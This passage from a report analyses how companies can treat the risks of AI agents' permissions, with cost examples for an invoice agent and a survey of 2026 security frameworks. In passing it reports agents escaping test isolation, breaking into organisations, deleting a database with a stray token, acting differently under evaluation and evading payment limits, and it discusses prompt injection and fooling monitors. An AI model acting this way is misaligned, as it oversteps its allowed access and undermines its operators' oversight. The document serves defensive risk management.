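The second row matters for agents because widening an agent's permissions can be a risk treatment decision too. Suppose a company lets its invoice agent release payments without a clerk, to collect discounts for paying early. The company is increasing a risk to gain something, which ISO 31000 counts as a treatment decision but ISO/IEC 27005 leaves to general risk management. A security team that works only from the ISO/IEC 27005 list could miss this change, even if it reviews every reduction in the agent's permissions.

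NIST uses "mitigating" for both making a harm less likely and making it less severe, but access rules often do only one of these. "Transferring" is also a little misleading because it suggests that the risk leaves the organisation. ISO/IEC treats transfer as a form of sharing, which is more accurate for agents because the company running the agent nearly always bears part of the loss.

### Options and controls

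An option is a decision about a risk, and a control is a measure that carries it out. If a company decides that its agent will never pay foreign suppliers, it has chosen avoidance. But the agent can still pay them until somebody changes its permissions to exclude them. Access rules usually modify a risk, but this one carries out a decision to avoid it.

A company may believe that it has treated a risk when it has only decided how to treat it. The opposite mistake is to install a control and assume that it works. ISO/IEC's definition of a control includes a note that a control may not have the intended effect, as OpenAI found when its agents got past the isolation around its cybersecurity test.

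### What each restriction changes

Restrictions can lower the chance of harm, reduce its size or shorten the time during which it can happen:

| Restriction | Chance of harm | Size of harm | Length of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Prevents direct changes, but not leaks | No cap on what leaks | Unchanged |
| Limit on each payment | Blocks only oversized payments | Caps each payment, not the total | Unchanged |
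| Limit on each run | Mostly unchanged | Caps the run's total | Can end a bad run early |
| 15-minute token | Lower for stolen tokens | Little effect on a misled agent | Shorter for each token |
| Window from midnight to five | Lower for misuse by day | Unchanged | Five hours a day |
| Clerk's approval | Lower if the clerk reads carefully | Unchanged after approval | Unchanged |

None of the standards lists shorter exposure as a separate option. It works by changing the likelihood and sometimes the consequences, so it is easy to overrate. The calendar window removes 79% of the hours in which the agent could make a payment. This removes the risk from anyone who takes over the agent during the day, but it doesn't remove 79% of the total risk, because the agent does all its work in the other 21% of the hours.

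Removing a risk source is different from setting access rules and from avoiding, sharing or accepting risk. If someone had deleted the stray token that PocketOS's agent found, the agent could not have used it, whatever permissions the token carried.

### Borderline cases

Whether *read-only access* is mitigation or partial avoidance depends on how the company describes the activity. Taking away the agent's power to pay is avoidance if the activity is "the agent pays suppliers", because the activity ends, but mitigation if it is "the agent handles invoices", because the agent carries on with less power. It is clearer to list the risks separately. Read-only access avoids the risk that the agent itself makes a bad payment, but does not reduce the risk that it discloses the supplier list. A clerk must then make the payments and may make errors too, which is a minor example of ISO's warning that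 a treatment can introduce new risks.

*Human approval* by a company's own clerk changes the likelihood of harm but does not share the risk, even though two parties take part in the decision. ISO/IEC defines sharing as an agreed distribution of risk with other parties, and if the clerk approves a fraudulent £9,900 payment, the company still bears the whole loss. Approval spreads some responsibility to the clerk, who may get the blame, but OpenAI holds that whoever deployed an agent remains responsible for the outcome. Approval would share the risk if an outside firm checked the payments and had agreed by contract to cover those it wrongly approved.

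The expiry of an access grant counts as risk avoidance only if somebody decided that the activity should end. If a company gives an agent access for a three-month trial and means to stop afterwards, expiry carries out that decision. If a program renews the grant every quarter, the activity continues. ISO/IEC defines retention as a temporary acceptance of gain or loss, so the trial amounts to retaining the risk until the grant expires and avoiding it afterwards.

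A company will probably stop monitoring a risk that it records as avoided, but if it records the risk as modified, it still has to document and review the risk that remains.

### An illustrative sum

Suppose a company runs a payment agent 10,000 times a year, and 0.1% of runs go wrong at a cost of $50,000 each. All the figures in this example are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. With no limit, the expected loss is

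10,000 × 0.001 × $50,000 = $500,000 a year.

The company now limits each payment to $2,000. A bad run makes 20 payments, so it can still lose $40,000, and the ten bad runs together lose

10 × 20 × $2,000 = $400,000.

Applying the same $2,000 to the whole run, as a cumulative limit, has a much larger effect. The ten bad runs lose $20,000 in all. The limit also stops 300 legitimate runs that needed to pay out more, and a clerk finishes those by hand at $20 each:

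10 × $2,000 + 300 × $20 = $26,000.

The limit per run would be worthwhile even if the agent were far more reliable. It saves $48,000 on each bad run and costs $6,000 a year in clerks' time, so it breaks even at one bad run every eight years, or one in 80,000 runs.

The $26,000 total is more sensitive to another assumption, that the clerk who handles blocked runs never releases a bad one. The limit blocks the ten bad runs along with the 300 good ones, so the clerk has to tell them apart. If the clerk releases one bad run a year, the company loses another $48,000, nearly twice that total.

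### When many runs fail together

Ten bad runs a year is an average, and averages are a good guide when failures are independent. Agents that share a model, a set of instructions and a checkpoint can fail together. Suppose that there is also a 1% chance each year that a faulty update makes 1,000 runs in a row go wrong before anyone notices:

| Rule | Loss when 1,000 runs fail | Added to the yearly average |
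|---|---|---|
| No limit | $50 million | $500,000 |
| $2,000 per payment | $40 million | $400,000 |
| $2,000 per run | $2 million | $20,000 |
| $2,000 per run, but the update also disables the check | $50 million | $500,000 |

In the last row, the company's expected cost rises from $26,000 to $526,000 a year, and 95% of it comes from an event that has probably never happened. The chance of ten years without the event is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. After ten such years, the company's records would still suggest that the agent costs $26,000 a year, and they would fit a company without the fault equally well.

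The average is also the same for a 1% chance of losing $50 million and a certain loss of $500,000. A large bank might be indifferent between them, but a firm with $5 million in cash would not survive a $50 million loss. For such a firm, the worst year matters more than the average one, so a limit on all runs together is worth having even if it almost never blocks anything.

### The case for treating access first

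Access rules should come before insurance, better training or closer monitoring if three premises hold: an agent needs access to do harm, enforcement outside the model works even when the model is misled, and the work lost to tight rules matters less than the risk they remove.

The premise that harm needs access is true of payments and deletions, but an agent can also do harm with words. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled. The company wanted the chatbot to talk to passengers, and no rule about files or accounts can separate its true answers from its false ones. The premise still holds if a conversation with a customer counts as access, but then access rules can treat the harm only by ending the conversation.

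An agent can also cause harm through access that nobody meant to grant. PocketOS's agent found its token in an unrelated file, and Claude broke into three organisations that had given it no credentials. The premise supports controlling everything an agent can reach, which takes more work than reducing the permissions someone deliberately gave it.

The claim that *outside enforcement holds* has better support. In March 2026, NIST received more than 80 substantive comments in response to its questions about agents. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* summarises them and finds wide agreement that defences inside the model are not enough. Some respondents cited research in which attackers who adapted to such defences got past them more than 90% of the time. An attacker who rewords an invoice might fool the model, but that would not change a payment limit enforced by ordinary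 code outside it.

But a checkpoint is software, and a capable agent may attack it. This is why one respondent, the coding-agent company Cognition, wants agents to run in virtual machines instead of containers. Containers on one computer share the core of its operating system, so a flaw there can let an agent escape. The assumption that a checkpoint will hold is sound for an agent misled by a planted sentence, but weaker for agents that are good at finding security flaws, as in OpenAI's test.

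The condition that *the lost work costs less* depends most on the particular job. FORGE's better policy cut ordinary task completion by 21 percentage points. If a rule stopped 21% of the 10,000 runs in the example, a clerk could finish those 2,100 runs for $20 each, or $42,000 in total, far less than the $480,000 in losses that the limit per run prevents. If each stopped run instead cost $300, perhaps because a customer gave up waiting, the lost work would cost $630,000, more than the losses prevented.

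Such a calculation leaves out some of the harm that strict rules can do. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less governed tools. TechInformed's *Aon flags AI governance gaps as insurance scrutiny rises* cites a finding by the security company Netskope that 47% of people who use generative AI still use personal AI apps for work, down from 78% a year earlier. The figure doesn't show how many of them were avoiding strict rules. Still, once an employee pastes the supplier list into a personal chatbot, the company's permissions no longer control what happens to that copy.

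Once a company has decided to use an agent for a job that acts on money, records or systems, the premises are good reason to start with access rules when treating the risk, but they don't show that the company should use an agent for that job.

### Not deploying the agent

NIST puts a go/no-go decision ahead of measuring and managing an AI system's risks. It also wants organisations to consider workable alternatives that don't use AI. In the example, clerks could do all 10,000 runs for $200,000, at $20 each. An agent without limits has an expected loss of $500,000, so the company would do better without it. With the $2,000 limit per run, the expected cost falls to $26,000 plus the agent's operating costs, and the agent is probably the better choice, especially since clerks make mistakes too. The company therefore has to sketch the access rules before it decides whether to deploy, or it may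 reject an agent that it could have made safe enough.

Avoiding the risk is better when ordinary software can do the job, or when a single error could be intolerable and no access rule can prevent it. According to the Technology Policy Institute, a submission from Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs 99.9% to 99.999% reliability. The agent in the example only just reaches the bottom of that range, and its ten bad runs a year, which may be tolerable in an accounts department, would probably not be tolerable in a power station's control room.

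A company can also avoid risk by keeping the agent out of part of a job. For example, it can have the agent match invoices with orders and leave new suppliers to people. The company gives up little of the benefit because most invoices come from suppliers it already knows.

### Insurance and contracts

Insurance suits losses that are rare, large and measurable in money, which are the ones that remain when access rules have dealt with the common ones. But it is hard to buy for agents. Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge* describes an exclusion proposed by the insurer WR Berkley that would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even where AI played a minor part. The insurer AIG told regulators that it had no plans to apply its own exclusions immediately. The law firm Fenwick notes that 2026 renewals may narrow cover through a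 definition or an application question, so a company could lose its cover without seeing a clause marked "AI exclusion".

Insurers worry more about many losses with a common cause than about a single large loss. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted in The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, thinks the industry could handle one loss of $400 million but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims with the same cause. Insurance pools losses that different customers suffer at different times, and a fault in a widely used model would affect many customers at once. However, cyber specialists cited in Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance* consider widespread catastrophic losses from AI unlikely in the near term.

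Nobody has good data on how often agents fail or what the failures cost. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a national database of AI incidents to fill that gap, and a federal backstop for correlated losses too large for private insurers. Until such data exist, a low premium is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

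PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that separate AI liability policies are available with limits from $2 million to $50 million. Suppose the company in the example buys $2 million of cover for its own losses, with a $25,000 deductible, the part of each claim that it must pay itself. If 1,000 runs fail with no access limit, the company loses $50 million, and at least $48 million of that is uninsured. With an access limit of $2,000 per run, it loses $2 million, and the policy could pay $1,975,000 of that.

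The payout depends on how the policy counts claims. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, lawyers who write about professional liability cover, point out that losses from an AI tool's repeated error might be one claim or many. The insurer would pay $1,975,000 if the 1,000 failures counted as one claim, but nothing if they counted as 1,000 claims of $2,000, because each would be below the deductible. A company that sets tight limits on its agents should therefore ask the insurer how it would treat many small losses from one fault, because those limits will produce that pattern.

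A contract with a supplier can also share the loss, but usually less than the customer hopes. When a provider operates the agent platform, OpenAI assigns the provider much of the responsibility for the service's security, while the customer remains responsible for the data and authority it gives the agent. This division benefits OpenAI, which is itself a provider, but it is reasonable because only the customer knows whether its agent needs to see salaries. ISO/IEC adds that how much of a risk is actually shared can depend on how clear and reliable the arrangement is.

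Neither insurance nor a contract prevents anything, which matters most for disclosures, since money cannot reverse them.

### Monitoring with rollback

Monitoring with rollback lets the agent act, watches what it does, and reverses the damage. The big advantage is that nobody has to write down the possible harms in advance, but damage can build up before someone notices. If a bad run makes 20 payments of $2,500 and a monitor stops it after the fourth, the company has lost $10,000 per run, or $100,000 a year. That is far less than $500,000 but still five times what gets through the limit per run, unless the company recovers most of the money.

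Rollback is the better choice when every action is reversible and the work is too varied for precise rules, as with an agent that edits documents under version control. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions similarly allows them to be reversed, provided somebody notices in time.

Monitoring is also the best protection against a checkpoint that has failed silently. The company in the example does 10,000 runs a year, or about 27 a day, so a faulty update would take about five weeks to spoil 1,000 of them. A clerk who compared the ledger with the orders every morning would stop it after about a day, limiting the loss to about $1.4 million instead of $50 million. This daily check is cheap, and in this example it protects the company more than any refinement of the limit could.

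*AAGATE* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a platform that combines monitoring with narrow access. Each outside action gets its own short-lived credential and passes through a single gateway. A second agent reviews actions before they happen, and a third can cut off the working agent. The promised "millisecond kill-switch" refers to how fast the platform can act on an alarm, not how fast it will recognise a problem. The reviewing agents also run on language models, so text that misleads the working agent may mislead its reviewer.

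### Training the model

Better training makes an agent less likely to attempt something harmful. If training halved the number of bad runs in the example, it would save $250,000 a year without an access limit, but only $10,000 with the per-run limit. A company that already has good limits therefore gains less from a safer model, at least for harms the limits cover.

Training may be the main treatment for harms that access rules don't cover. It can teach a model to notice that an invoice is for boxes that never arrived, or to tell a passenger that it doesn't know the refund rules. But most companies can't train the models they use. They can choose a different model or wait for an update, but an update reaches every customer at the same time, so they would all share any fault it introduces.

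Training is a poor substitute for an access rule where an attacker can keep trying, but an agent that must use judgment within its permissions needs both.

### Accepting what remains

In the example, the $2,000 limit per run leaves $20,000 of expected loss. Suppose a $1,000 limit would halve that loss but block another 600 legitimate runs. The company would save $10,000 in losses but spend $12,000 on clerks, so it should keep the $2,000 limit and accept the remaining risk. Accepting risk is the right choice when the next treatment would cost more than it saves. For a low-stakes agent, such as one that sorts meeting notes, that may be true of even the first treatment.

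ISO/IEC defines risk acceptance as an informed decision, so an organisation can't accept a risk it has never estimated. The decision belongs to a *risk owner*, a person or body with the accountability and authority to manage the risk. A developer who gives an agent an account-wide token to save time usually has neither. Accepted risks still need monitoring and review, because a loss of $2,000 per bad run that is tolerable at 10,000 runs a year may not be at a million.

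ISO/IEC notes that residual risk can include risks nobody has identified, so the $20,000 covers only the risks the company knows about. A risk owner can't make an informed choice to accept an average loss of $20,000 without also knowing that the rare shared fault could cost $50 million.

A company can accept only its own losses. When Andrew's assistant cancelled a stranger's place in the gym class, the stranger bore the harm without having agreed to the risk. NIST's framework calls for documenting the residual risks to an AI system's end users and to the organisations that acquire it. That helps people who can read the document and decline to use the system, but the stranger on the waiting list was not a user of Andrew's assistant. Under ISO's advisory guidelines, the reasons for a treatment go beyond economics and should take account of an organisation's obligations and the views of its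 stakeholders, including people its decisions affect. The $2,000 limit may therefore be too generous for harm to outsiders, even when the calculation supports it.

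## What AI risk frameworks say about agent permissions

Much of the official guidance available to the invoice agent's owner recommends least privilege, but it gives few figures, and very little of it is binding on the company.

### The guidance from six cyber security agencies

In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States published joint advice, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Its premise is that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. The agencies' term "privilege compromise" covers any agent that has more access than its job requires, even if no attacker is involved. An administrator who gives the invoice agent the clerk's whole role has therefore already caused a privilege compromise.

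Their main example is close to the invoice agent. An organisation lets an agent manage purchasing approvals, gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, when it installs the agent. Over time, other agents come to trust whatever the purchasing agent produces. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the purchasing agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. A useful log would therefore have to record who or what prompted each action, as well as which agent carried it out.

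In another example, a customer support agent gets broad access at start-up, and the system keeps relying on that approval. An attacker who compromises a scheduling component can then reach account functions that should need a new check for each request. Issuing a new token every 15 minutes would not fix this if the system never reconsidered the original approval.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend limiting an agent's access to the exact resources, operations and timeframes it needs. They say credentials should expire when the job is complete, and extra rights for a sub-task should end with the sub-task. High-impact actions need just-in-time credentials. Agents must not change their own privileges, and any delegation needs an expiry time and a record of who granted what. The agencies set no maximum number of minutes, payments or renewals, so each company still has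 to work out its own limits.

The frameworks are more specific about approval. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need a person's consent. Examples include system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. A request to delete logs waits until a person has reviewed it.

The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Approval by agents is a weak check if they share a model or read the same planted text. In OpenAI's test, an agent that had hesitated carried on after another agent posted "GO".

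### Low-risk tasks only

The same guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This is partly risk avoidance, because the organisation gives up using agents for other tasks. For repetitive work, the agencies also suggest considering other solutions, including dropping processes that have little value.

The agencies conclude that organisations should begin with low-risk tasks, expand in stages, and assume that agents may behave unexpectedly until security practices and standards mature. The limit to low-risk tasks is therefore meant to be temporary. This helps explain why the agencies also give rules on high-impact actions, which an organisation would have little use for if it kept agents to low-risk tasks. But they don't specify what would count as mature, so a company cannot tell when it may lift the limit.

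They also leave the classification to the organisation, which should rate an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Classifying actions rather than whole jobs makes sense because matching invoices with orders is probably low-risk, while paying the invoices may not be. A company that follows the advice could let the agent match invoices but remove its permission to pay them, leaving payments to a clerk.

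Progress from one stage to the next depends on continuous evaluation of the agent, but the agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluation. A good test record is therefore weaker evidence for widening access than it seems, and the limits on the next stage should keep potential harm tolerable even if the record is misleading.

None of this binds anyone. The text is general advice, and the agencies disclaim responsibility for losses that result from relying on it.

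### NIST's work so far

NIST has published a good deal about agents in 2026 but has not yet issued a set of controls for them. Its report AI 800-5, by Riggs and colleagues, summarises opinions that others gave NIST and imposes no requirements. Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that these threats hold back adoption. They wanted the government to provide implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

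The Technology Policy Institute reports that the most common request was to extend existing frameworks instead of building a new one. Amazon, Microsoft and many others asked for *overlays*, which adapt a general list of controls to a particular kind of system. NIST's general list is SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls that US federal agencies must use for their own systems and other organisations may choose to use. The catalogue already includes "least privilege", and an overlay could turn it into specific instructions for an agent with tools.

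No such overlay exists yet. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists single agents and groups of agents among five proposed use cases. The only outline available there, from January 2026, is for predictive AI, which includes systems that forecast or classify. The project changed its name on 20 October 2026 because an executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The new name does not limit the overlays to unusually powerful systems.

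NIST's work on identity has gone further. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper published in February 2026, describes a possible project on applying identity standards to agents. In a reply published by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, coalitions asked for delegation that is "precise, limited, and enforceable". They wanted a person to be able to authorise one task without handing over a password or giving the agent unrestricted access.

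In October the project produced ten principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). They give each agent its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes are higher. The agent must not be able to alter the record of its actions. The tenets also distinguish what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try.

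These ten tenets are sound, and they address Hardy's confused deputy problem more fully than least privilege alone. According to Biometric Update, stopping such an attack requires four of them together: delegation, least privilege, a policy kept separate from the agent, and deterministic access decisions. NIST says that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide, and its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* page invites comments on a rolling basis. The tenets are therefore a design target, and a company cannot yet assume that a product it buys satisfies all ten.

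### October's practices for agents that look for gaps

After the break-ins during OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests, US agencies also issued advice for the companies that train and test the most capable agents. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which contains ten voluntary practices. The NSA and CISA had also worked on the six-agency guidance.

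The practices include limiting an agent's access to what its task requires, using infrastructure only once, and restricting communication between agents to intended channels. Network access should go through a monitored gateway and, where possible, be limited to a strict list of addresses. In addition to limiting network access, developers should tell the agent clearly which systems are in scope, an instruction that Anthropic's tests lacked.

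The biggest difference from the May guidance is that NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities frequently. An agent's risk then depends on the privileges it could obtain as well as those it was assigned. In OpenAI's test, a list of permitted addresses would not have contained the agents, because they got out through an internal service they were allowed to use. A risk assessment also has to cover what each permitted service can reach and what would happen if an agent took control of it.

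The document defines a *control incident* as significant uninstructed action by an agent that breaks its operator's limits, such as an unauthorised payment. "Uninstructed" excludes anything an attacker told the agent to do. If the invoice agent splits a payment to get around a limit, that could be a control incident. If it obeys a planted notice of new bank details, the payment counts as an instructed action, which the document does not treat as the primary cause of a control incident. This distinction is useful for studying how models behave, but it would be a poor basis for counting losses, since the same missing permission check may have allowed both payments.

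National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes practices under which organisations should assess the risks before a training run, evaluation or deployment, and begin only when their leadership is satisfied that the residual risk is acceptable. The practices are aimed mainly at developers and testers, though they may also apply to companies that deploy AI agents. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that they leave the victims of rogue agents dangerously exposed. Hugging Face, for example, could not have set the limits on OpenAI's test, so it needed strong controls on its own systems.

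NIST has since reported on a May workshop about responding to AI incidents. Participants pointed out that isolating one computer may not stop an agent connected to many services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The report identifies a need for more work on revoking credentials and on containing an agent according to what it is authorised to reach. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its main guidance on incident response and write more guidance for autonomous agents.

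### Broader frameworks and the EU's law

OWASP's list of risks for agentic applications is more like an engineer's checklist than the other broader texts are. Two of its ten entries deal directly with permissions, one on the misuse of tools and the other on the abuse of identity and privilege. The remedies include short-lived credentials limited to one task and human approval for actions with serious consequences. The list is voluntary, although a customer could contractually require a supplier to follow it.

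The *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, published in February 2026 by the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, applies NIST's general AI risk framework to agents. The profile, which is also voluntary, bases the strength of oversight and containment on the agent's autonomy. A company could use it to decide how closely to govern the invoice agent, then turn to OWASP or the six agencies for specific controls.

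Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from January 2026, puts more weight on choosing suitable uses for agents. Organisations should also set limits in advance on an agent's autonomy, tools and data. People remain accountable and must approve actions at significant checkpoints. The framework is also guidance, and following it does not relieve a company of its legal duties.

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires the organisation to assess its AI risks, choose treatment options and controls, and write a treatment plan. Designated managers must approve the plan and accept the residual risk. The standard has no separate list of permissions for agents. It is voluntary, but an organisation that wants a certificate must meet its requirements. A certificate shows that the organisation has a process for deciding what its agent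 may do, but not that the agent's payment limit is low enough or that the accounting system enforces it.

Of these texts, only the European Union's AI Act is law. Article 9 requires a risk management system for *high-risk* AI, a category that covers AI in certain regulated products and listed uses such as screening job applications. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for risks it cannot eliminate, and judge the remaining risk acceptable.

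The article does not mention agents or least privilege, and whether it applies depends on what a system is for, not on whether it acts through tools. An agent that filters job applications would be covered once the high-risk duties take effect. The invoice agent probably would not, since paying suppliers is not a listed use, even though its permissions might be far more dangerous. Narrowing the recruitment agent's access is a natural way to reduce risk by design. If that agent can reject candidates without a person's involvement, the provider could probably remove that power, and would need a good reason to keep it.

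### Why frontier frameworks start with the model

Frameworks for *frontier* models, the most capable ones, use "risk treatment" in another sense. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Campos, Papadatos and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI propose treating risk through containment, deployment controls, and assurance processes, which supply evidence that the model is safe. Containment here mostly means preventing people from stealing the model or gaining access to it in other ways, whereas an invoice agent's permissions limit what the agent can reach.

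The method links a risk indicator, which measures how dangerous the model could be, to a control indicator, which measures how strong the safeguards are. When the risk indicator crosses a set threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching level, chosen to keep the remaining risk within what the developer has declared tolerable. In a hypothetical example, a developer might decide that a model which completes half of a set of difficult break-in tasks may be released only if its safeguards stop 99% of attempts to misuse it for such tasks. The proposal has no legal force unless a law or contract adopts it.

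Developers have good reasons to measure capability. They must decide whether to release a model before they know what permissions thousands of customers will give it. Some harms, such as helping someone plan a cyber attack, need no access to a customer's systems. A very capable model may also find access that nobody granted. The company with the invoice agent, by contrast, can't change the model's capabilities, but it can decide whether the agent may alter a bank account.

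Assessing an agent's risk requires measuring both its capability and its permissions. A modest model with an account-wide token can delete a database, as happened at PocketOS, and a strong model with few permissions may break out of a weak container. The October practices combine the two approaches by recommending that developers of highly capable agents apply least privilege and use controls that account for the agent's ability to defeat them.

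### The frameworks compared

| Framework | Limits on resources and time | Conditions | Residual risk | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and five partners | Exact resources, operations and timeframes; credentials expire with the job | Human approval for high-impact actions | Start with low-risk tasks; name risk owners | Nobody |
| Design tenets (Booth) | Minimal, temporary and revocable access | People involved when stakes rise | Tenets applied according to risk | Nobody |
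| Agent overlays (NIST) | Not yet drafted | Not yet drafted | Not yet drafted | Nobody |
| October practices (NIST, NSA and CISA) | Necessary access only; strict network list | Task scope stated; communication through intended channels | Leaders satisfied before a run starts | Nobody |
| OWASP list | Few tools; short-lived access for one task | Approval for serious actions | Left to the organisation | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |
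| Berkeley profile | Containment suited to autonomy | Oversight suited to autonomy | Managed under NIST's general framework | Nobody |
| Singapore framework | Limits on tools, data and autonomy | Approval at significant checkpoints | People remain accountable | Nobody |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Chosen by the organisation | Chosen by the organisation | Managers must accept it | Organisations seeking certification |
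| EU AI Act, Article 9 | No list; reduce risk by design | Controls for risks that remain | Must be judged acceptable | Providers of high-risk systems, once the duties apply |
| Campos and colleagues | Containment of the model | Safeguards tied to capability | Within a declared tolerance | Nobody |

The texts with the most detailed advice on permissions have the least legal force. The six agencies describe limits that they cannot require anyone to adopt. Article 9 is legally binding, but it leaves the provider to work out the limits. A company can close part of this gap by writing the agencies' advice into its contracts or its ISO/IEC 42001 treatment plan.

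### Restrict agents or govern wider use?

The six agencies want organisations to keep agents away from sensitive work for now because agents are unpredictable, their parts interact in ways that are hard to foresee, and methods for testing them are immature. An organisation that starts with low-risk tasks can learn from small failures before it gives agents tasks where failures could be large.

Industry groups worry more that useful agents will never be deployed. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argues that overly prescriptive or blanket regulation could hold back agents while doing little for privacy or security. Its members would benefit from lighter rules, but the argument has some merit. A ban on all sensitive tasks would rule out both an agent that only reads medical appointments and one that can change prescriptions, although their risks differ greatly. According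 to the Technology Policy Institute's summary of the comments to NIST, Amazon presented constraints as infrastructure that makes wider use possible.

CCIA argues against regulation, and the six agencies offer only advice, so their positions conflict less than they seem to. But the agencies would keep an agent out of a sensitive job until there is good reason to trust it there, while supporters of wider use would allow it once suitable controls are in place. NIST's admission that current technology does not meet all of NIST's tenets supports the agencies' caution for jobs that depend on the missing controls. It is a weaker argument against using the invoice agent, because that agent's most important limit is a payment cap in an ordinary accounting system.

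### Fixed rules or judgment at run time?

All the agencies accept checks while an agent is running, but they disagree about what those checks should be based on. A fixed rule, for example, compares a payment with a limit set in advance. A check that relies on judgment at run time might instead use a score for how unusual the agent's behaviour looks, or another model's assessment of whether the action suits the task.

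The argument for fixed rules is that no one can get around them by persuasion. NIST's tenets call for deterministic access decisions. At a conference on 21 October, Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal said "You can't expect the model to protect itself" and recommended putting controls outside both the agent and the model, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology.

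But fixed rules can miss harm that comes from a series of permitted steps. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, told NIST that access control leaves a residual risk that only oversight at run time can address. It suggests exploring *risk budgets*, which cap an agent's cumulative exposure over a long task. This would extend the nightly payment limit to other actions. Reading one customer file might use one point and sending an outside email ten, and the agent would have to stop when it had used all its points. Someone must still choose the point values, and if they choose badly, the agent could send a single disastrous email with plenty of budget left.

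Besides fixed limits, the six agencies recommend trust scores that fall when an agent behaves oddly, a second agent that checks new tasks against policy, and permissions that shrink automatically after unexpected behaviour. The safest way to combine fixed limits with these judgments is to use the judgments only to remove permissions. The payment limit then still applies if a monitor misses a fraudulent invoice, and a supplier whose honest invoice is wrongly flagged waits an extra day for payment.

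### A person at every step, or only at the important ones?

US officials disagreed about human oversight at the October conference. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said a human always has to be in the loop. He also stressed that agencies must keep personal information and sensitive law enforcement material from leaving their networks through AI. Such a leak can't be undone, which is a strong reason to involve a person beforehand.

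Rudolf Rojas, who leads security work at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step after cutbacks and with limited contract support. He would rather have AI agents do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring. According to MeriTalk, he would not give an agent his own privileges, and he considers today's models too immature for that without strong risk management.

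Some invented figures show why staffing matters. Suppose an agency runs 50 agents, each taking 200 actions a day, and a person needs 30 seconds to check an action:

50 × 200 × 30 seconds = 300,000 seconds ≈ 83 hours a day.

Checking 10,000 actions a day at 30 seconds each is full-time work for more than ten people. If only 2% of the actions are serious enough to need approval, one person can check them in 100 minutes, and would have time to spend much longer on each. But this depends on rules that pick out the right 2%, because nobody will review the other 9,800 actions before they happen.

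Phogat's phrase "in the loop" might require a person to approve every action, or only to supervise the work and be able to interrupt it. If he meant the latter, his position is closer to Rojas's than it sounds.

NIST favors fewer approvals. In an August 2026 post, it listed overuse of human approval among the poor practices that will bring back old vulnerabilities, along with shared credentials, static tokens and overly broad access, according to Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*. The six agencies likewise reserve mandatory approval mainly for actions that are costly or hard to reverse.

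NIST mentions one alternative, a "flight plan", which the Japanese technology site @IT describes in *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*. A person approves a range of actions before the agent starts, and the system stops the agent if it goes outside that range. The clerk might approve tonight's run for 40 invoices from known suppliers, up to £50,000 in total, and be asked again only about the rest. This suits the invoice agent well because its work is much the same every night, but it is a poor fit for a task like "find out why sales fell", where the person would have to approve a plan before anyone knew where the agent needed to look.
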